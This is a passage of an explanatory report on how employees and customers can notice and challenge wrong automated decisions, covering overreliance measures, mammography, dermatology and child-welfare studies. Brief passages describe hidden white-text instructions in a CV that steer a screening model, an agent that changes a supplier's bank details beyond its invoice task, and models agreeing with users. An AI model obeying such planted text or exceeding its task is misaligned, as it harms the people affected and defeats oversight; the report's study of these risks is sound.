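# Transparency and user education about automated decisions: what employees and customers need to know to question AI output

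## What does it take to question an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person or case, or that a human makes based largely on the system's output. Legal definitions are often narrower, and some cover only decisions in which no human took part. Banks use these systems to approve credit, employers use them to screen job applicants, hospitals use them in diagnosis, and public agencies use them to determine who qualifies for benefits. Some systems apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning, which extracts patterns from past data, and many newer ones use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

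All of these systems are sometimes wrong, and the organisations that run them usually rely on someone to catch the errors, either the employee who works with the output or the customer, patient or claimant whose case it concerns. To make this more likely, they offer transparency and education. A notice tells an affected person that AI played a part in a decision, or why the organisation decided as it did. An explanation is any account of why a system gave an output, whether it shows the most influential inputs, similar past cases or written reasons. Education ranges from a half-hour online module to practice on cases with known errors. How much any of this helps depends on what the person can do with it.

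### Who decides, and who sees the result

Sometimes the AI advises and a person decides, as when a radiologist reads a mammogram beside a suggested score. That person can stop an error before it takes effect. Sometimes the AI decides alone, as when a lender's website refuses a loan within seconds and the applicant is the first person to see the refusal. An AI agent, which is a model with access to software tools, can also act on its decisions. It can send emails, change records or issue refunds, taking many steps towards a goal that someone gave it, and it may have acted on a mistake before anyone looks. An employee who reads only the agent's final summary has not checked the steps it took.

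An automated system that is meant only to advise staff can end up making the decisions in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say, but they frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding on its own and supervise it accordingly. That seems right, because a signature on a form is weak evidence that the person who signed it made their own judgement.

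Employees and customers also face different obstacles when they question an automated decision. An employee sees hundreds of outputs and can learn what a normal one looks like, but doesn't know some facts about the case that the customer knows, such as how much the customer actually earned in March. A customer usually sees only one output, so she has nothing to compare it with and cannot tell a fault in the system from a harsh but correct result.

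Experience teaches employees when to question an AI only if they find out the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learned to discount an always-wrong chatbot when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the chatbot still swayed them 48% of the time. Many workplaces provide little of this feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and she never learns whether the applicants she turned away would have repaid.

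Employees can also be given more power than customers, who can at best reopen their own cases. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS distinguishes staff who merely use a system's recommendations from operators who supervise the system and may intervene. It asks that operators have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal.

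### Four conditions for a useful challenge

Suppose a benefits agency's system cuts a woman's payments because it attached another person's wages to her file. Four things have to be true for her to get the money back.

She has to know that AI was involved. The EDPS points out that people often do not, and she may otherwise assume that a caseworker studied her file and had reasons for the decision. She then has to notice that something is wrong, which is much harder if the payment shrinks by four per cent than if it stops. Next, she has to be able to check the decision. She cannot compare "a change in your circumstances" with her payslips, but if the letter names the employer and the amount, she can spot the stranger's wages at once. Finally, somebody must have a duty to respond and the power to change the result. The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), an international forum of data protection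 authorities, refers in its 2025 resolution on human oversight to requests for a "timely human review". Timeliness matters because a review does little for a tenant who lost her flat months before it took place.

A challenge fails if any one of the four conditions is not met. If each condition held for 80% of affected people, independently of the others, only about 41% would meet all four (0.8⁴). Improving an already adequate notice does not help people who fail at the last step.

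The same conditions apply to employees, but different ones tend to go unmet. Employees usually know that a score came from a machine, but it is less certain that anyone will act on their objections. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Client advisers had formal authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

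Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call such powers "pseudo-options" in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, because they only seem to let a person influence the system. Their own list of conditions, written for the person who supervises a system, partly overlaps with the one above. The supervisor needs causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions (actually wanting to reduce the risk). Knowing, noticing and checking are all parts of epistemic access, but they are worth separating because they fail separately and need different remedies, such as a label on the decision or access to the underlying records.

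Self-control and fitting intentions have no direct counterpart among the four. Customers rarely lack a motive to protect themselves, but the officials who answer them may lack a motive to protect them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Staff who have a duty to respond therefore also need time and permission to find that the system was wrong.

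### Errors and suspicious behaviour

Most faulty outputs are ordinary errors. The system is working as its developers built it, on the data it was supposed to receive, but gets the case wrong. Others suggest that somebody has interfered with the system, or that it is doing something nobody asked for.

Tampered inputs are one example. A job applicant may hide white text in his CV that instructs the screening model to rate him highly, and the EDPS mentions road signs altered to mislead a self-driving car. Impersonation is another example. A fraudster may send a message posing as the bank's AI assistant, or use a cloned voice to give an employee instructions in her manager's name. A third is an agent that exceeds its task, such as one that is asked to reconcile invoices and also changes a supplier's bank details.

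Ordinary errors and suspicious behaviour require different checks. A person can find an ordinary error by comparing the output with the facts of the case. That comparison can miss suspicious behaviour because the output may still be correct. For example, the white-text applicant may be the best candidate, and the invoices may balance. To detect the problem, a reviewer needs to see where the input came from or which actions the agent took, and the final answer alone doesn't show either.

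The response should also depend on the type of problem. After an ordinary error, it may be enough to correct the case and keep count. After a sign of tampering or of an agent acting outside its limits, correcting one case does not remove the cause, and the organisation needs to stop the process and preserve the records. Past accuracy is a poor guide in these cases because a fraudster picks the inputs that reviewers are least likely to question. Vigilance alone is not enough either. The EDPS argues that systems need built-in safeguards against operating beyond their intended function, even where operators know the limits.

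### Measuring whether people catch errors

For ordinary errors, two rates describe how well a person handles AI output. The overreliance rate, P(accept | output wrong), is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. The underreliance rate, P(reject | output right), is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Both rates are needed to describe it because a person who accepts everything has an underreliance rate of zero but an overreliance rate of 100%.

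These terms describe what people do, whereas automation bias is a tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It is one of several causes of overreliance. A clerk with ninety seconds per file may accept a wrong output for lack of time, without any bias. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also use "overreliance" for delegating a decision to a system when one should not. This broader definition is useful for agents, where the mistake may be handing over the task at all.

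An invented example shows how the two rates interact. An AI system handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 50 of the 100 errors, and wrongly overturns 45 of the right outputs.

| | AI output right | AI output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Reviewer overturns | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Her overreliance is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Her underreliance is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The final decisions are right in 855 + 50 = 905 cases. She caught half of the errors, and accuracy rose from 90% to 90.5%.

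The gain is so small because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so that a low rate of mistaken reversals eats up a high rate of catches. In general, if the AI is right with probability *a*, and O and U stand for the reviewer's overreliance and underreliance:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − U) + (1 − *a*)(1 − O)

Review improves on the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)(1 − O) is larger than *a*U. For this reviewer, the break-even point is an underreliance of about 5.6%. The break-even point falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 and the reviewer still catches half the errors, five mistaken reversals among the 990 right outputs, or about 0.5%, would cancel the benefit.

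Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally serious. If the 50 corrected errors were wrongful refusals of disability benefit and the 45 new ones were small overpayments, the review was well worth doing. If it instead corrected small overpayments and introduced wrongful refusals, it did harm, even though accuracy was 90.5% in both cases.

Organisations often track an easier measure, how often staff agree with the system, but the same agreement rate can produce very different final accuracy. The reviewer above agreed with the AI in 905 cases. With the same number of agreements, a reviewer who overturned only errors would reach a final accuracy of 99.5%, while one who overturned only correct outputs would end at 80.5%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker case: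 if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking both the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, which for the reviewer in the table would be 50% and 9.5%. Both figures look good, and only checking the overrides themselves, which the checklist also asks for, would reveal the 45 overrides that replaced correct outputs with errors.

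Asking people how much they trust the system is no better. Trust is an attitude, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whether or not they trust it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow and weak at mathematics but still relied on it heavily. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues used a questionnaire scale that included trust. People's scores rose with both their accuracy (a correlation of 0.26) and their overreliance (0.22). A manager who saw the score rise after a training course could not tell from it whether people had become more accurate or more overreliant.

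Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise the two probabilities in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, objecting that the usual definition judges people by how each case turned out. Someone with no other evidence acts sensibly by following a 90%-accurate adviser, but will still accept some wrong outputs. They propose looking at the cases where a person's own judgement differs from the AI's, and comparing how often the person sides with the AI with how often an ideal reasoner would, given the same information. They then distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

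The objection is sound if the purpose is to diagnose or blame the reviewer. The reviewer in the table reversed 95 outputs from a system that made 100 errors, which is about the right number, but nearly half of the outputs she reversed were correct. Telling her to trust the AI less, or more, would not address her difficulty in telling which outputs are wrong. For the customer, however, it doesn't matter whether the reviewer was unlucky or careless. The safeguard exists to reduce P(accept | output wrong), the share of errors that get past review and reach people.

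Published figures on overreliance need careful reading because researchers use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and give a formula that counts only cases in which people start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one, as a share of all cases in which they initially disagree with the AI. This isolates the influence of the advice but leaves out people who were wrong from the start and received the same wrong answer from the AI, even though their errors also go through.

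All these measures also treat an output as either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly tested them on tasks with a fixed correct answer, while LLM-written text often has none. A ten-page case summary may contain two false statements among eighty true ones. To measure a reader's overreliance on it, someone has to mark each statement as true or false and record which false ones the reader accepted.

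## How often do people notice that an AI output is wrong?

When researchers plant errors in an AI system's output, people who get no special help usually miss more than half of them. Experienced people catch more of the errors but still miss some.

The best-known demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The system was simulated, so the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard score for breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

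| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms for which the AI made a wrong suggestion. But all three groups also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying the AI. The overreliance rate may also be lower than the table implies, since a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

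These figures describe how radiologists responded to a simulated system in 2023, not a product in use. For that reason, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against generalising them to practice. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also artificial. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how well the same radiologists would have done without one.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. With three readers in each group, this is weak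 evidence that long experience makes people immune to false AI suggestions, but it does show that such suggestions can lead people away from a correct judgement.

### Rare errors and routine approval

Checking AI output is tedious when errors are rare. Suppose an output takes 30 seconds to check and one in 500 is wrong. An employee would have to check for more than four hours, on average, to reach one error, and her attention would probably drift long before then.

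People can become worse at noticing errors when the system becomes more accurate. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, cites earlier work by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people often stop evaluating outputs critically once they think a system is highly reliable. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer let 50 of 100 errors through. If a better system makes only 10 errors and she, now less alert, catches one, nine get through. Customers are better off, but the reviewer adds almost nothing to their safety.

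AI agents may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. The AI company Anthropic built its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show overreliance, because most of the commands were probably safe.

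Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue cannot fully explain the failures, since about five in six testers missed the command even near the start. It may not fully explain the decline either, because testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

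There are two reasons to treat the 13.6% figure with caution. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been more careless than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to announce that an automated check would replace most manual approvals. It says the check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the true rate would have to be several times higher before manual approval looked like a dependable safeguard.

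The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections surely reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. But a plan is also easier to judge than a single command, because the user can compare it with what she wanted. To judge a command, she has to understand what it would do to her files.

Many people let an AI agent work without approving individual steps. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems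 unusual. That may be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

### Early suggestions and missing information

An early suggestion changes how a person looks at the evidence. Psychologists call it anchoring when a judgement stays too close to the first answer someone sees. A radiologist who has just read "probably benign" may look for signs that fit and stop when she finds them. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti reviewed, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

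First impressions of the system itself have a similar effect. Nourani and colleagues, also in the review, varied whether people saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. The radiologists in the mammography experiment likewise saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Most organisations also introduce new software with a demonstration in which everything works.

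Distrusting AI doesn't reliably protect people from its errors. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality than advice labelled as human, but they relied on it anyway. This is another reason not to use a trust survey to estimate how many errors staff will catch.

Some people miss an error because they never look at the contrary evidence, while others see the evidence and follow the system anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first weak automation bias, which it associates with negligence, and the second strong automation bias. Putting the relevant records on the same screen as the score may help someone who wouldn't otherwise have opened them, but it does little for someone who has read them and still defers to the score.

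Not every study finds automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested decisions about whether to end teachers' contracts and found that participants followed the algorithm selectively: they were more inclined to act on a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than on a similar score for a Dutch teacher. Two other studies in the review also found no automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. This may be worse for the person subject to the decision than uniform overreliance, because reviewers are then least likely to catch errors that fit their prejudices.

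People have more trouble noticing what an AI system leaves out than what it wrongly includes. Matzen and colleagues found that users had more trouble detecting a target that the AI had missed than recognizing a false alarm. A false alarm shows the user where to check, but a missed target gives her no reason to look in any specific place. If a summary of a patient's file lists the wrong allergy, the doctor can check that entry against the file, but if the summary omits an allergy, she has to read the whole file to find out, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

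Experience seems to help less with omissions. Romeo and Conti report that the less experienced radiologists in the mammography study were more likely to accept a category that was too high, but errors of omission were similar in all three groups.

### Fluent text and the reputation of AI

Language models can make errors harder to notice because people ordinarily treat well-written prose as a sign that its author knows the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that models imitate experts through citations, structured answers and a confident tone, and state fabricated facts in the same style as true ones. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes an error harder to spot when the user already believes it. These causes are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the clinical studies it identified had directly tested whether fluent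 text increases automation bias.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test. The researchers showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

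The researchers then measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

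Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with explanations of roughly 60 to 115 words and 0.57 with a single statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The difference is too small to show that longer explanations made people worse at spotting errors.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so their changes made the final answers slightly worse. Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its internal confidence, with phrases like "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. People judged more accurately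 whether the model was right, but their own answers didn't improve, because most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

Current models answer such questions correctly far more often, but readers may not have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes. Rarer errors could well be harder to catch.

The label on advice matters too. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, a study from the University of Osaka revised in 2026, asked 87 students how much of each of 30 Japanese news articles a human had written. Ten articles were entirely human-written, ten came from GPT-2, a very early language model, and ten were mixed. After a first estimate, each student saw another estimate, either from ChatGPT (GPT-4) or from a fellow student, and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far the students moved:

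weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who starts at 40, receives advice of 80 and ends at 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and fellow students' advice a weight of 0.326, although the two sources were almost equally accurate (0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In further sessions in 2025, students gave ChatGPT a weight of 0.505 and linguists 0.551. The linguists' estimates were, if anything, slightly less accurate, though unlike the students they had not been paid for accuracy.

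The students' own first estimates were about as good as the advice, so giving the advice a weight of roughly 0.5 was reasonable. They gave ChatGPT's advice close to that weight and their classmates' advice much less, so the results don't suggest blind faith in ChatGPT. The study does show that people weighted advice by its source when they had no feedback on its quality. An organisation that presents a weak tool as "AI" could benefit from the same reputation.

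People are even worse at judging suspicious content without help. Fu and Hanaki cite a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 studies in which people tried to recognise deepfakes, which are synthetic media made to pass as real. Average accuracy was 55.5% overall and 52% for text, so an employee who tries to recognise a forged message from its wording alone does little better than chance.

### How call screeners dealt with wrong scores

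Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than much of this evidence suggests. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the children and adults involved. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

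*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some of the scores were wrong because live database queries were returning zeros for some counts and yes-or-no indicators, so part of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. Some mismatches arose because information about the adults in a case changed later. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

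Hotline staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labeled as mandatory to investigate, and 57% of those it labeled that way by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, even though each override required a supervisor's approval. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had often been right to worry.

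The workers had good sources besides the score. They heard the allegation itself, which the tool did not use, and they could open the administrative records, where the missing history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People usually find omissions hard to notice, but these workers may have caught so many understated risks because a worrying call gave them a reason to look, whatever the score was.

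De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions and could not vary the working conditions, so they cannot say which of these advantages mattered most. "Wrong" here means that a score differed from what the model should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family. The contrast with mammography is also limited, since the screeners overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and the very experienced radiologists correctly rated 45.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

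A worker can also decide a case well, by trusting the call over the score, without suspecting a fault in the database. The county discovered the problem only some time after introducing the tool, which did not display its inputs. The researchers think that workers might have spotted the zeros if it had, but they also think it possible that workers would have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records.

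### What makes detection more likely

Information that the model did not use probably matters most for noticing errors. Seeing the same evidence is not enough, since the radiologists in the mammography study had the image and still followed wrong suggestions. The hotline workers, by contrast, had an allegation that the model had never processed. A loan officer could get similarly independent information by phoning the applicant's employer, but not from the fields that went into the score.

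Knowledge of the subject helps people reject wrong AI output. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, in which those with better diagnostic skills or specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI recommendations. Knowledge of AI is a less certain advantage. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. Moderate knowledge may increase people's confidence more than their skill.

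People also need time to check an AI's output. Cao and colleagues varied how much time people had before and after they saw the AI's suggestion. Less time to make the final decision increased the suggestion's influence, while more time with the problem beforehand encouraged people to trust their own judgement. The effect was weaker in tasks that required more reasoning. The time needed depends on how hard the output is to verify, so a quota that is reasonable for checking addresses may leave too little time for checking medical summaries.

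Finally, people look harder for errors when they expect to find them. This is the most awkward condition for an organisation to meet, because nobody wants a system to fail more often just to keep its reviewers alert. An organisation can instead create that expectation by letting people see the system's failures early. In the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who met the system's weaknesses first made fewer errors, but they also underestimated what it could do.

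## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

Explanations usually make people accept an AI system's output more often, whether it is right or wrong. Most systems are right most of the time, so people's average accuracy often goes up. But people also tend to accept more of the errors that the organisation relies on them to catch. Experienced professionals may be an exception, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

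To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers have to compare AI recommendations that come with explanations to recommendations that don't, because a comparison with no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. They also have to count cases where the AI was right separately from cases where it was wrong.

### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did both in an experiment with 623 people with no medical background, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for that version.

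Each participant looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that contributed to the diagnosis, or three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

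An image classifier made the diagnoses. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that is now old, received each diagnosis, right or wrong, and wrote an explanation supporting it. The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed with AI assistance, in percentage points.

| What people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
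| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column, so the more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who gave a wrong diagnosis when the AI was wrong had agreed with the AI, so a 21.1-point fall in accuracy is also a 21.1-point rise in overreliance.

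Lay people were also poor judges of the written explanations. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, participants did better with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, and the advantage was clearest for explanations the dermatologists had rated low in quality. Zewe adds in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

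One of the misleading explanations concerned an unusual but benign mole that the AI had mistaken for a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and someone who looks for it in an irregular mole will probably find some. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited real criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. A lay person who checks the explanation against the photograph could therefore become more confident in the wrong answer.

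The evidence that written explanations do more harm than a bare diagnosis is fairly weak, because each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses. After adjusting for age, gender and other differences between participants, the researchers estimated the extra harm at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model might write more cautiously, but its explanations for wrong diagnoses might also be more convincing.

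### How a better average can hide more missed errors

Suppose a hospital had to choose between the bare diagnosis and the written explanation for lay users. On the figures in the table, adding the explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6) and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If those effects stayed constant and the AI were right with probability *a*, the explanation would change average accuracy by:

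4.8*a* − 6.5(1 − *a*) percentage points

This is zero when *a* = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. Above that accuracy, the written explanation gives a higher average than the bare diagnosis.

The AI in the experiment was right 83.3% of the time. Over 1,000 images, people with a written explanation would give about 40 more correct answers than people without one on the 833 images the AI got right, and about 11 fewer on the 167 it got wrong. Their average accuracy would be 2.9 points higher, even though they would catch fewer of the AI's errors. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the gain would be 4.2 points, but people with an explanation would still be less likely to reject a wrong diagnosis.

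The same arithmetic shows that lay people would do better without the AI if it were right less than 63% of the time when giving a bare diagnosis, or less than 61% when giving a written explanation. Both thresholds are above 58%, so on these figures the written explanation has the higher average for any AI accurate enough to be worth using, and a manager who compared only averages would always choose it.

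The 58% break-even point is rough. It would be about 6% if the extra harm were 0.3 points, the lower end of the confidence interval, and about 66% if the harm were 9.3 points, the upper end. The effects are also unlikely to stay constant, because people who often see a system fail would probably trust it less. But even 66% is far below the AI's accuracy in the experiment, so written explanations would still have been better on average there.

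Whether the explanation is worth having depends on how serious the mistakes are. In the example above, it prevents 40 mistakes and causes 11. If each mistake it causes did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each one it prevents, people would be better off without it. That could easily happen with melanoma, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and a missed case leaves a cancer untreated. Most of the improvement that Xu and colleagues found with AI assistance was on ordinary moles, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms.

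An ordinary pilot would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose a company tests written explanations on 500 outputs, of which 25 are wrong. If the effects were the same as in the skin experiment, staff would correctly handle about 23 more of the right outputs and miss one or two more of the wrong ones. The extra misses would look like chance, and the pilot would look like a success. To measure how explanations affect people's ability to catch errors, the company would have to include many more outputs it knows to be wrong.

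### Did physicians resist the wrong explanations?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and got a different result. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any of the four formats. Written explanations helped them least overall, raising the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was correct by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 25.8 for the bare prediction. That difference was not statistically significant.

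*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by the lead author's own department at Columbia, Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), quotes his interpretation that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it.

The physicians had a much harder task than the lay people. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with help from a list of 445 skin diseases, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician could also have replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one without changing her accuracy. Stable accuracy on these cases therefore doesn't show that physicians recognised the AI's errors.

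Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers were on cases that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this label partly measures skill, because each participant saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who could not have diagnosed those cases would count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

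Written explanations did help the physicians in one respect, by making them better at judging when they were likely to be right. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. This could prevent harm even if their diagnoses are no better, because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the diagnosis was wrong.

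The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's diagnosis. In half of the conditions, people gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the other half, they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, and it was later hidden while they reconsidered. Final accuracy was about the same either way. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. But the study had only 153 physicians across eight conditions, so that increase amounts to about four people. This is too few to establish how much physicians' experience protects them, but it is a reason to test the order of steps in larger groups.

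Another study of clinicians, led by Sarah Jabbour and published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, tested whether they could use explanations to recognise bad advice from an AI. Michigan Engineering reports that this did not work as well as regulators had hoped. Jabbour says it is difficult because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

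### Students who already had the right answer

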